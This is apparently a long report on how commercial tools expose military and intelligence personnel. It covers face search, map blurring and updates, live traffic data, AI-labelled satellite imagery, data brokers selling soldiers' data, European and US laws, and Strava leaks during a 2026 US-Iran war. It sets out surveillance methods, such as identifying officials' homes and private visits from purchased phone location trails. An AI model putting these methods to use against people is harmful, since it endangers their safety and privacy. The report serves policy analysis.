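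*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human spying will become more important as AI spreads. The CIA recruits spies, so it has a reason to favor that view. Officials who warn about surveillance also have a reason to stress how difficult it makes spying, since they want money and recruits to deal with the problem. Neither side says how many officers lost their cover, or how many of those losses were due to commercial products.

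### Exposures that helped identify suspects

It may seem odd to count some of these cases as harm, since they concern the Skripal and Gebrev poisonings, which were attempted murders, and Flight MH17, where everyone aboard died. The Washington Examiner reports that Maria Adela's cover identity belonged to a set used by GRU officers, several of whom prosecutors had indicted over the two poisonings. Russia was not going to identify these people, and without journalists, identifying them might have taken much longer. Exposing Maria Adela was also useful to NATO, though The Insider did not accuse her of poisoning anyone.

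The objection holds in these cases. Naming a suspected poisoner benefits the public, even though it exposes a secret operation. But face recognition was only partly responsible, because in the case with the fullest account, investigators also relied heavily on the numbering of the passports and on leaked records. Banning public face search engines would probably have slowed such investigations rather than prevented them.

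Despite this benefit, the tools can still endanger officers whose work most readers would support, and the people who meet them in secret. The same software can be used to search for a poisoner or for a dissident's contact at a foreign embassy, and a company could tell these searches apart only by knowing who was searching and why. Clearview limits who can buy its searches, while PimEyes asks users to tick boxes agreeing to its terms.

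## 2018–2026: Online maps, traffic data and satellite images

A blurred patch on an online map can draw attention to a military site, just as Maria Adela's missing records drew reporters' attention.

### Yandex's blurred sites

The Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* describes how the researcher Matt Korda found more than 300 deliberately blurred places on Yandex Maps, Russia's leading map service, in 2018. All were in Israel and Turkey. They included airfields, bunkers and barracks, but also small, plain buildings in the middle of city blocks. The blurring suggested that these buildings were important, which an ordinary satellite picture would not have done, and its edges showed how far each site extended.

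Korda then looked up the same places on Google Earth, where the pictures were coarse but unblurred, to see what was there. The blurs on Yandex also confirmed his earlier guesses that four sites were Israeli air defence batteries, which he had based on the interference their radars caused.

Korda assumed that the Israeli and Turkish governments had asked for the blurring. According to Quartz's *Every significant military facility in Israel and Turkey was just exposed*, Yandex said that its map of Israel matched the blurring on the Israeli government's own public map, and that its map of Turkey followed local rules. If so, anyone could already have compiled much of the list of Israeli sites from the government's map.

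Korda thought the blurs revealed every significant military facility in both countries. That is probably an overstatement, because a government might not tell a map company about its most secret sites. A blur also doesn't show why someone wanted to hide a place.

Reducing the quality of the whole picture keeps sensitive sites from standing out. Under a 1997 American law, US companies could not publish pictures of Israel sharper than those already on sale elsewhere, which in practice meant nothing finer than about two metres per pixel. This hid details of a barracks and the school next door equally. Malaysia instead asked Google not to blur its sensitive sites because it expected the blurs to reveal them, according to Trajectory's *When Selective Blurring Backfires*.

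### New pictures of missile sites

A map company can also expose a site by improving its map. According to Taiwan News, Google released three-dimensional views of Taipei and three other Taiwanese cities on 13 February 2019, as part of a worldwide project it had announced in 2012. Software builds such views from overlapping photographs, and it models a missile launcher in the same way as any other object. Chin (2019), in *New Google Maps Images Reveal Taiwan's Hidden Missile Sites*, reports that the new views showed a base for Patriot air defence missiles and the offices of two intelligence agencies. The Taiwanese broadcaster PTS reported that users could read the serial numbers on the launchers.

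Taiwan sent a task force to Google's offices to ask for changes. It had also asked Google in 2016 to blur satellite images showing new structures on an island Taiwan holds in the South China Sea. Google told reporters then that it had not yet blurred anything in response to such requests, according to Fortune (2016). Trajectory, however, lists India, Australia and France among the countries whose requests Google has granted.

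The Taiwanese defence minister pointed out that Patriot launchers are mobile, so the base's location did not reveal where they would be in wartime. The same argument does not apply to the two agencies' offices, although China probably knew those addresses already.

Google's satellite map update of 12 October 2024 showed Ukrainian military positions and equipment, Kyiv Post reports, citing Andrii Kovalenko, who runs a Ukrainian government centre for countering disinformation. In early November, Kovalenko complained that Russians were circulating the images and that the weekend had delayed Google's response. His centre had talked to Google about faster responses in September, according to UNITED24 Media. He also complained, according to The Record, that Google did not promise to update the map until the story became public.

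Google replied that the pictures were more than a year old and came from widely available sources, and that it intentionally avoided publishing recent images of conflict areas (Kryzhnyi (2024), *Google reacts to images with Ukraine's defence infrastructure appearing on Google Maps*). A year's delay protects equipment that has since moved, such as a launcher, but not fixed sites such as bunkers. Kovalenko did not say which sites or equipment had appeared, so outsiders cannot judge how much the pictures helped Russia, which has its own military satellites. On 7 November, 26 days after the update, he announced that Google had fixed the problem (Kryzhnyi (2024), *Google removes Ukrainian military infrastructure from its maps*), but Google could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

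These mistakes are hard to prevent because a company that does not know where the secret sites are cannot check for them before an update. A government could give the company a list, but others would want to steal it, and Korda's search shows how easily outsiders can reconstruct such a list from the finished map.

### A traffic jam near the Ukrainian border

Satellite maps are usually months or years old, but Google Maps also shows live traffic. It colours roads by how fast vehicles are moving, using anonymous location data from Android phones, as the motoring site Carscoops explains.

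At 3.15 a.m. on 24 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis saw a traffic jam on Google Maps near the Russian city of Belgorod. He had warned about the names and dates on Strava four years earlier. The jam spread slowly towards the Ukrainian border and disappeared there. Lewis tweeted that someone was on the move. He later said he and his colleagues were probably the first to see the invasion, according to Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*.

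He could not have concluded much from the jam alone, since a crash or roadworks could have caused it. But two days earlier Lewis's team had a radar picture from a commercial satellite that showed Russian armoured vehicles lined up in columns nearby. The picture showed that a large unit was ready to leave, so the team could use the traffic map to tell when it left.

Lewis thought the phones almost certainly belonged to ordinary drivers who couldn't get onto the road because the army was using it, not to Russian soldiers, as many people who replied to him assumed. Google did not answer Vice's questions, so this is still an inference, but it fits the way the map works. Google's data doesn't show tanks without phones, but it does show the drivers stuck behind them, so the column would have shown up even if the army had confiscated every soldier's phone. Few people are on the road at that hour,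 so a few phones were presumably enough to register as a jam.

Within days, Google switched off the live traffic display in Ukraine to protect people there (Vincent, 2022, *Google disables Maps traffic data in Ukraine to protect citizens*). This would not have hidden the jam Lewis saw, which was in Russia, but Russian analysts could have used the same method in Ukraine, where slow traffic might reveal an army column or a crowd of refugees. Lewis told Vice that his discovery would seem "maybe less cool" if the Russians could spot a Ukrainian offensive that way. Google could remove the display for the whole country with one decision, whereas Strava's privacy settings depended on each soldier's choices.

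### MizarVision

Lewis and his colleagues had to recognise the columns in the radar picture themselves. MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in 2021, uses AI to do this kind of work on a much larger scale. In late February 2026, as American forces gathered for the war against Iran, it began publishing satellite pictures of them with the aircraft, ships and missile batteries labelled.

MizarVision uses AI to scan commercially available pictures, according to the aviation trade publication FlightGlobal. It has no satellites of its own. Developers train this kind of software on many labelled examples until it can pick out a particular type of aircraft or ship in a new picture. The software has a narrower use than general-purpose models, which can also work out where an ordinary photograph was taken, but it saves work that used to require many trained analysts.

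About a day before the war began, MizarVision reported eleven F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base, seven parked and four on the runway. It also combined images with flight-tracking data to follow an American patrol plane from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where an aircraft carrier was operating, and suggested that the plane was there to protect the carrier.

The company claims much more in its marketing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* quotes claims on the company's website that it "exposed" the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups and followed the build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president "months in advance". The company also says it can track the transport of American missiles in Asia "in real time". A person in China's private defence industry who knows the company's platform told the newspaper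 that it had no real-time access to American imaging sources.

Some analysts doubted these claims because the capture of the Venezuelan president seemed to take Beijing by surprise. But a company could count ships for months without learning what operation was planned. American officials had stronger doubts about a rival company, Jing'an Technology, which published what it said was a recording of two stealth bombers communicating and later deleted it.

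The published pictures are good evidence that MizarVision could find and count large, distinctive equipment on bases and at sea. They don't prove that it could track anything continuously. Neither FlightGlobal nor The Philadelphia Inquirer tested how often MizarVision's labels were right.

In May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision for publishing images that detailed American military activity, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) cites an ABC News report that American defence intelligence believed Iran was using the company's images for targeting.

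At least some of the data was supplied inadvertently, since aircraft and ships broadcast their positions for safety. The source of the pictures is less certain. A group of Chinese scholars and former officers compared them with the satellites' orbits and concluded that most came from American and European companies. Vantor, a large American supplier, said it sold nothing to Chinese entities. Its competitor Planet Labs said that MizarVision was not a customer and that none of the wartime pictures came from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American researcher, thought MizarVision bought many of its pictures from a Chinese satellite operator. If Western pictures reached MizarVision through resellers or other customers, the companies that took them exposed American forces unintentionally, whereas a Chinese operator that knowingly sold it pictures of American bases would have done so deliberately.

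### The wartime limits on satellite images

Planet restricted its images in three steps, starting a week into the war, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). On 6 March it delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped releasing images of the region indefinitely, backdated to 8 March, with exceptions for urgent needs and the public interest. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

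Vantor also limited access but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request from the US government. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, the company had never given news organisations pictures of American or allied forces.

The government could have ordered the companies to stop. Since 1992 American satellite operators have needed a licence that lets the government block images for national security, which is known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used this power. A 2020 update to the law promised that any restrictions would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, but the government can avoid these limits by asking companies to restrict images voluntarily. Companies have good reason to agree because the government is their biggest customer, as the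 researcher Ollie Ballinger points out in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026).

Journalists had just shown how useful satellite images were. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Reporters used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as an American Tomahawk. President Trump denied American involvement, but a US military investigation reportedly concluded that the United States was responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Bellingcat's head of research says in the same article that even a two-week delay in getting images means investigators have to qualify their findings more carefully while events are still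 developing.

The limits made reporting harder but did not stop it. In May the Washington Post examined 15 American military sites and counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment, far more than officials had acknowledged. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the reporters started with 128 satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European civilian satellite programme. One of the reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that recent Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt that the images from Iranian media were genuine.

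European satellite images are free but coarse. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels each cover a square ten metres across, about the size of a house, while a commercial image with half-metre pixels covers the same square with 400 pixels. A researcher with only the Sentinel-2 image may see that a building has gone, but usually not what it was or what kind of weapon hit it. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, raises this problem for war-crimes investigations in Gaza and adds that the restrictions make it harder to assess what displaced people need and whether their camps are safe.

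Aid groups and journalists can buy sharper pictures from non-American companies such as Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per picture. At $200 each, weekly pictures of 50 camps for three months would cost about $130,000.

It is doubtful that the limits protected American troops. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite one did. He suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. His argument works well for ships and aircraft, which move, but an enemy could still use a month-old picture to check whether an earlier strike had destroyed a radar. A more serious weakness in the limits was that Iran had other sources of pictures. The Post's count began with pictures that Iranian media had published, and the US government accused Chinese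 companies of supplying Iran with more.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access to its Middle East images. Companies were still limiting pictures of the region at the end of the year, however. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The space-commerce official Kevin O'Connell warned that China could easily sell its own pictures of the same places.

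## 2023–2025: Buying the data openly, and the first laws against its sale

Planet and Vantor could withhold satellite images because they knew who their customers were, but data brokers often didn't ask who was buying. In 2023, Duke University researchers funded by the US Military Academy at West Point tested this by trying to buy data on American soldiers.

### What the Duke researchers bought

For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) searched the websites of 533 data brokers and found the word "military" more than 7,000 times, including in product names such as "Hard Core Military Families". They then emailed 12 American brokers.

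The researchers hadn't sought the university's permission to use deception, so they told brokers the truth but disclosed as little as possible. They gave only their first names, said they were doing market research, and did not mention Duke unless a broker asked. They emailed from a newly registered domain that had no website. Later they contacted four of the brokers again from an address ending in .asia, through a connection that appeared to be in Singapore, to see whether a foreign buyer would face more questions.

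Two brokers objected that the buyers were not a verified company, and one also asked whether they planned to publish their research or share the data with policymakers. Two others wanted a confidentiality agreement before describing their data in detail. Some of these checks protected the brokers more than the soldiers. One broker said it would have to verify the buyers' identity by phone unless they paid by bank transfer. They paid that way and received the data.

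Three brokers sold data to the American address, and all three sold again to the .asia address. One had asked the American buyers for a sample of the advertising they would send to people on the list, but dropped the request when they said they would not contact anyone. It didn't ask the .asia buyers for a sample, though it offered them fewer kinds of data.

The researchers bought eight lists for 12 to 32 cents a record. At the prices they give, the roughly 50,000 records cost about $10,400 in total, though some may describe the same people. Every list included people's names. One list gave the health conditions of 15,000 military personnel. Another gave soldiers' religion, net worth and credit rating, and whether they had children at home. A third, sold to the .asia address for 12 cents a record, included an interest in gambling.

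Some of this information may have been wrong. One broker promised that 90 per cent of its data would be accurate, but it seemed to verify only the email addresses. Even if the broker kept its promise, a list of 5,000 soldiers could contain 500 bad records. A foreign intelligence service looking for a few soldiers in debt could tolerate that error rate more easily than an advertiser could.

A curious broker could have found out that the buyers were from an American university, because the invoices carried the address of a Duke building and the .asia website stated the connection. The purchases therefore show that brokers asked few questions, but not that they would have sold to an obvious foreign agent. Justin Sherman, who led the study, told The Record that the test was "kind of the floor" of what a foreign state could do, since Russian spies are allowed to lie and can set up shell companies.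 He is probably right, because a shell company with a decent website might have satisfied the brokers who objected.

The team asked about location data but did not buy any. One broker refused to sell locations around military bases. Another said it would be easy to work out where people lived, including on a base, and then stopped replying. Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members’ Data for Pennies, Study Finds* describes a seller that would not provide data from inside a base but would provide data about people who visited one. Sherman called it "ridiculous" to think this restriction would protect them.

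### The free sample from Germany

A year later, reporters from Netzpolitik, a German news site on digital rights, and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) obtained a free sample of location data from Datastream Group, a broker in Florida. They reached the broker through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that introduces buyers to data brokers.

Meineck and Dachwitz, in *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, report that the sample contained 3.6 billion locations in Germany from about two months at the end of 2023, linked to around 11 million advertising IDs. The sample was meant to sell a subscription from Datastream, which offered a continuous, almost real-time supply of phone locations from around the world for around $14,000 a month.

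The first stories appeared in July 2024. The American magazine Wired then joined the reporters for a second investigation, of American and NATO bases. In *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking US Soldiers and Spies*, published that November, Wired found as many as 12,313 devices at or near 11 military and intelligence sites. That is only about one in 900 of the IDs in the sample, but anyone with a map of the bases could pick them out. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, quotes some of the figures. The reporters found 38,474 location records from up to 189 devices at Büchel, an air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons, and 191,415 records at Grafenwöhr, where American troops have trained Ukrainian soldiers on tanks.

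The reporters inferred people's jobs from where their phones went. A phone that is in barracks every night probably belongs to a soldier, and one that arrives from a nearby village every weekday probably belongs to someone who works on the base. The location data also shows where the phone's owner lives, and the address can lead to a name. Meineck and Dachwitz write that some people's addresses were in the telephone directory and their employers were on social media. In this way the reporters identified a senior official who handled security matters at a federal ministry and a person who worked for a German intelligence service.

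The trails also revealed visits that a spy could use for blackmail. According to heise online's *Media research*, the reporters could follow people with access to sensitive areas from their barracks to private addresses, supermarkets and sometimes brothels.

The method can misidentify a phone's owner. A phone recorded at a base every weekday may belong to a cook, an electrician or a civilian clerk, and one recorded "near" a base may belong to a driver who was only passing. But an error about someone's job matters less to a spy than to a journalist, because an electrician with access to a restricted building is also worth recruiting.

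Errors in the data are a more serious problem. Meineck and Dachwitz found that some of the device IDs and times were wrong. The Netzpolitik team explained in a later article that brokers sometimes attach invented IDs to real locations to make a file look bigger. If that happened here, one phone may appear as several, which inflates the number of devices and splits each person's movements across different IDs. Wrong times make identifying individuals even harder, because an analyst needs to know where a phone spends the night to tell a home from a workplace. Neither error changes the recorded locations, so the sample is stronger evidence that phones at these sites were exposed than of how many there were.

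Germany's defence ministry told the reporters that every member of the armed forces was very likely exposed, at work and in private, "like every cell phone user". The interior and defence ministries said they regularly warned staff about the risks, and that foreign intelligence services would generally use all available means, including buying data. Yet the interior ministry opposed banning Germany's own services from buying such data, according to heise online. The American government had the same conflict of interest, because its own agencies bought location data.

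### A dispute over the source

The reporters knew which company had sent them the data but could not establish where it had originally come from. 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel* reports that when Senator Ron Wyden's office asked the broker, Datastream, it replied in a letter that the ultimate source was Eskimi, an advertising technology company in Lithuania.

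Eskimi denied this in a statement by its chief executive, saying that it is not a data broker, sells no data of any kind and has never had a commercial relationship with Datastream (Eskimi, 2025). The company says the journalists gave it only a few details about the dataset, but enough to show that the data wasn't Eskimi's. It also says that Datastream is no longer active and that Wired changed its article after Eskimi complained.

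Some later accounts treat Datastream's claim as fact. *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says investigations "found" that a Lithuanian company had sold the data, but they found only that Datastream had said so. Datastream had a reason to pass on the blame. Eskimi had a reason to deny selling the data, though a company can't easily prove that it never sold something, even if that's true. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Eskimi sold the data, and Datastream had been able to offer it for sale without showing where it came from.

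### EU and NATO staff in Brussels

In 2025 reporters showed that data on the movements of the European Union's own officials was for sale, although the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had applied since 2018. *Targeting the EU*, by Netzpolitik, BR and newspapers and broadcasters in three other countries, describes two more free samples, with 278 million locations in Belgium. According to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*, the most recent dataset was from July 2025, a year after the first German stories.

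| Place | Locations | Devices, at most | Average per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchel air base (2023 sample) | 38,474 | 189 | 204 |
| NATO headquarters | 9,600 | 543 | 18 |
| European Parliament | 5,800 | 756 | 8 |
| European Commission headquarters | 2,000 | 264 | 8 |

The Belgian samples covered only a few weeks in 2024 and 2025 and contained much less data. Eight records from inside an office would reveal little about a typical employee. But some people's data differed greatly from the average. A digital rights activist who gave the reporters her advertising ID appeared only once, while the data showed where a Belgian journalist lived and had been on holiday.

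From these samples the reporters found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU. Three were in senior positions, including a top Commission official and a diplomat. Two of the five confirmed that the data was right. Five is the minimum number of people who could be identified from the hundreds of devices, because the team used simple methods and paid nothing. A subscriber would receive new locations continuously, which could fill gaps in the data over time.

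NATO said it had taken measures against the risk but wouldn't say what they were. It also asked the reporters not to connect any phone at its headquarters with a named person or any other place. The Belgian military was preparing a directive that strongly advised staff against apps that reveal where they live or work. The reporters thought this wouldn't address the problem, since almost any app might leak locations. In January 2025 they had described another sample from around 40,000 apps.

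### Why European law did not stop the trade

On paper, the GDPR already forbids most of this trade. According to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, Netzpolitik's overview of the investigation, users' consent is valid only if they know who will receive their data and for what purpose. They can't know this if hundreds of companies may pass the data on. The law also limits data to the purpose for which a company collected it, so data collected for advertising should not be sold on the open market. Germany's federal data protection commissioner is among those who consider the trade illegal.

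The companies in the chain are hard for European authorities to regulate, for different reasons. Datastream was in Florida, where those authorities have little power. Datarade is in Berlin, but the city's data protection commissioner concluded after a preliminary review that the GDPR probably doesn't apply to it, because it only introduces buyers to sellers and doesn't handle the data. Authorities had more success with apps. The regulator responsible for WetterOnline, Germany's most popular weather app, confirmed that the app had shared precise locations without valid consent, and the company tightened its rules. WetterOnline was only one of thousands of apps in the January sample.

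Authorities also depend on complaints, and people complain about companies they know. Complaints can alert authorities to a badly designed cookie banner, but few people have heard of the broker that holds their location history.

Politicians disagree about whether Europe needs a new law. Moritz Körner, a member of the European Parliament, thinks the GDPR is clear enough and that the authorities are failing to enforce it. In 2025 the Commission told its staff to change the advertising settings on their phones, but saw no immediate need for regulation. Earlier that year it had abandoned a proposed law on online privacy that had been stalled since 2018. Germany's consumer protection ministry and consumer organisations wanted to ban tracking for advertising altogether.

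The July 2025 dataset suggests that a year of publicity and limited enforcement was not enough. It can't show whether determined enforcement would work, because nobody had tried it. A ban on tracking would let regulators look for the tracking code in an app instead of following the data through every later sale. But it would meet strong opposition because many free apps would lose income. The conservative member Axel Voss suggested a narrower ban on reselling especially sensitive location data, along with a requirement that brokers register.

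### The breach of Gravy Analytics

Screening buyers does not protect the data from theft. In January 2025, hackers threatened to publish a huge collection of phone locations apparently stolen from Gravy Analytics, one of the best-known American brokers. Experts considered the first extracts genuine, according to *Databroker Files*, Netzpolitik's collection of its reports. Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, found more than 30 million locations in one extract, including some at military bases, the White House and the Kremlin.

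Gravy also owned Venntel, which had supplied location data to American agencies. Those agencies could restrict what their own analysts searched for, as the Defense Intelligence Agency had done, but such restrictions did not protect the copies that brokers kept. The theft was an ordinary hack rather than an inadvertent exposure, but it was possible only because Gravy had collected location data on so many people, most of whom had never heard of it.

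### American limits on foreign buyers

American law did not generally forbid the sales that the Duke researchers and the journalists had exposed. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which took effect that June. It prohibits data brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data includes precise locations and information revealing that someone serves in the armed forces. If a Chinese company had bought the Duke team's lists after the act took effect, most of the sales would have been illegal.

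The act covers data that a broker gives away, including free samples, as well as data it sells. But its definition of a broker leaves out companies that collect data directly from their own users, so an app can still sell what it gathers itself. The act protects only people who reside in the United States, which may exclude a soldier stationed in Germany. It also doesn't require a broker to make other customers promise not to resell the data, so a company in Singapore with no visible link to Beijing could buy a list and pass it on.

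The Justice Department's rule on bulk data took effect in April 2025, and duties to audit and keep records followed in October. It prohibits American companies in general, not only brokers, from selling large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to certain countries, even if the seller has removed the names. As issued, the rule covered the four countries in the act plus Cuba and Venezuela. A sale counts as large if it brings the total sold to the same buyer over the previous 12 months above a threshold.

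| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | more than 100 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | more than 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | more than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | more than 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers, such as linked device and account numbers | more than 100,000 people |

The rule is stricter for data about government personnel and sites. It sets no minimum for precise locations inside 736 listed areas, so selling even one record from these areas to a Chinese buyer is prohibited. It also sets no minimum for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government personnel, including soldiers.

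The German sample would probably have exceeded the ordinary threshold. A phone counts if it can be linked to an American, wherever it is, so if only one in ten of the 12,313 devices near the military sites belonged to Americans, more than 1,200 would count. The rule doesn't treat contact details as sensitive when they are linked only to other contact details, so it may not cover a Duke list with only soldiers' names, home addresses and phone numbers, though the 2024 act would. The rule would cover the Duke lists with health conditions or credit ratings.

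The Justice Department tried to limit resale by requiring any American company that sells such data to a buyer in another foreign country to have a contract forbidding the buyer to pass it on to the six countries. The seller must also report violations that it learns of or suspects. This is better than the act, but it still depends on the seller finding out about the resale. The rule does little about a front company inside the United States, because a sale between two American companies needs no such contract. It forbids evasion, but a broker that never asks who its customers are is unlikely to notice any. It also largely fails to cover foreign brokers that get data from foreign apps.

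Both measures remained in force in 2026. That May, Satter (2026) wrote in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that military officials had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data against American forces in war zones.

### Orders against individual companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the companies selling the data. *Data Brokers Selling Overseas U.S. Military Location Data* (2024), published in November by the campaign group Demand Progress, cited Wired's report that the FTC was preparing cases that would formally treat American military bases as protected sites. Two weeks later, the FTC announced settlements with Gravy Analytics and Venntel, and with Mobilewalla, the broker that had retained data from advertising auctions.

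The orders became final in January 2025 and last for 20 years. They prohibit the companies from selling data about sensitive places, including military installations, clinics and places of worship. Mobilewalla must also stop collecting data from auctions for any purpose other than bidding. The order against Gravy and Venntel has exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so the government can still obtain data for those purposes.

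An order binds only the companies it names, so another broker could take part in the same auctions, receive the same records and sell them. Deleting the records made inside a base also leaves the rest of each phone's trail. An analyst would see a phone leave a house every morning, disappear near the same gate and reappear there in the evening. The gap could show where the base was, and the house would still identify the phone's owner.

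The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, proposed a broader rule in December 2024. It would have treated brokers that sell information such as income and credit scores as credit reporting agencies, which may sell reports only for purposes listed in a 1970 law, such as deciding on a loan. The rule would have restricted the sale of some of the data the Duke team bought, but it would have done less to limit the sale of phone locations. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

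Phone companies face an older and stricter law. Techdirt's *location data* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one in favour of the communications regulator's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations. The law does not cover a weather app that collects the same person's location on the same phone.

Some states have gone further than Congress. Maryland's privacy law, one of the strictest in the country, prohibits the sale of sensitive personal data to any buyer, so in principle buyers can't get around it by using front companies. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that in August 2026 campaigners accused brokers of breaking this law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies.

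## 2026: Location data in the war between the United States and Iran

The new limits on selling Americans' data to hostile countries had been in force for less than two years when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded with missiles and drones against American bases across the region. The two sides had agreed a two-week ceasefire by 9 April, and more than 50,000 American troops were in the Middle East, according to QOSHE's *Centcom chief* (2026), a reposted news report. Fighting resumed in July. President Trump paused American strikes on 24 July, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), but Iran was still attacking a base in Jordan in September.

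### What Central Command told Congress

On 14 April US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, told Congress in writing that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to "target or surveil" Americans in the region. It said it had passed the reports to the staff who protect the troops. The Office of Senator Wyden (2026) published the answers on 28 May, with a letter to the Pentagon from 14 members of Congress from both parties.

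The lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had never before confirmed such targeting in an active war zone. Central Command, however, confirmed only that it had received reports, not that they were accurate. The phrase "target or surveil" also covers watching people without attacking them. Central Command named no adversary and described no incident, and the lawmakers told the Pentagon that their requests for more information had failed, Satter reported for Reuters.

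Central Command's other answers showed that it still left much to individuals. It did not ban personal phones. A policy letter of December 2025 told personnel to turn off location features when they didn't need them, review their privacy settings periodically and limit what they shared in public. The restrictions tightened as the alert level rose, and on the first day of the war the commander raised it to the level with the strictest restrictions. Central Command acknowledged that turning off location features on commercial products does not always fully disable them. Congress had also asked whether personnel had to disable the advertising ID on their own phones, and the reply mentioned no such requirement.

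Congress then asked whether government phones in the region had the advertising ID turned off. The answer began with "Yes", but it showed that administrators had turned off personalised advertising while a setting called "Ad Targeting Information", which users could edit, was still on. The lawmakers took this to mean that the phones still had a working advertising ID. The Pentagon's information technology agency was testing a way to disable the ID. Central Command was also moving its phones to a new management system that could turn off location services completely, and expected to finish on 6 May, almost ten weeks into the war.

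The last question was whether government vehicles were sending their locations to the manufacturers. Central Command referred Congress to the individual services, which are responsible for the contracts. French military counter-intelligence had a similar concern and by August was warning French bases about Teslas and cars from the Chinese manufacturer BYD, as well as Strava and the dating app Tinder, according to Intelligence Online's *BYD, Tesla, Strava, Tinder… La DRSD met en garde les bases militaires* (2026).

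### Runs at bases that Iran attacked

On 12 August, the British broadcaster Sky News published the investigation that included the Navy contractor whose runs moved from a base to a hotel. It found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in several countries before and during the war, according to *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026). 华商网's *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026) adds that these users had publicly uploaded several thousand activities, and that most used their real names. 凤凰网 reports that the runs also showed people moving between bases, including some that public maps don't mark.

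The team counted accounts that had recorded exercise at the bases, and not all of them belonged to American soldiers. Some users were contractors, and others may have been allied troops or people who had left before the war. Users can also upload false runs, as somebody did at the Israeli bases. Even if all 1,300 accounts had belonged to American service members who were there in April, they would have represented less than 3 per cent of the force. But an observer can learn a lot from a few people, as Le Monde did from three runners at the French submarine base.

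Regular runners at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan stopped posting their runs in March. They started again in April, mostly around the barracks. According to 华商网, 76 per cent of the runs at the base began or ended at the same housing block. On 17 July an Iranian attack struck the base's housing and killed three soldiers.

Most of the runs began at housing, as expected, since people tend to start a run where they live. The runs are dated, which makes them more useful than the undated 2018 heatmap. A run from a particular block in April shows that somebody was probably living there then, which a satellite picture of the roof may not show. It does not show that the block was still occupied in July. The Chinese report's headline overstates the finding. It gives 76 per cent as the share of runs that coincided with the places Iran bombed, but that figure describes one block at one base.

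Iran struck the American naval base in Bahrain in the opening hours of the war. The contractor then moved to a hotel in central Manama, the capital, and ran laps around its grounds. Six days after those runs began, a missile hit the hotel and injured two Pentagon employees. According to 华商网, the Sky team thought the data could expose people's locations and routines, but Iran has not confirmed that it used Strava to choose targets.

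Strava responded to Sky by pointing to its privacy controls, much as it had responded to Le Monde in 2024. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Strava users sharing sensitive data from US bases targeted by Iran* (2026) said fitness data had been a well-documented source of intelligence for over eight years.

### A French carrier and 519 people at British bases

In March, Le Monde had located the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle through a naval officer's public Strava profile. It showed that he had jogged in circles on board on the 13th, northwest of Cyprus. The newspaper compared the run with satellite images, which placed the carrier very close by, according to Dawn's *Running app reveals location of France aircraft carrier in Mediterranean* (2026).

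France had publicly announced the deployment, and the American military news site Task & Purpose points out that carriers are not especially hard to track. But the run revealed the ship's exact position in near real time. A ship's position soon goes out of date, because at 20 knots it covers almost 900 kilometres in a day. But the officer uploaded a run every day, so anyone who had found his profile could have looked for a new position each morning. He had also been running in Copenhagen in late February, shortly before the carrier left the Baltic Sea for the Middle East.

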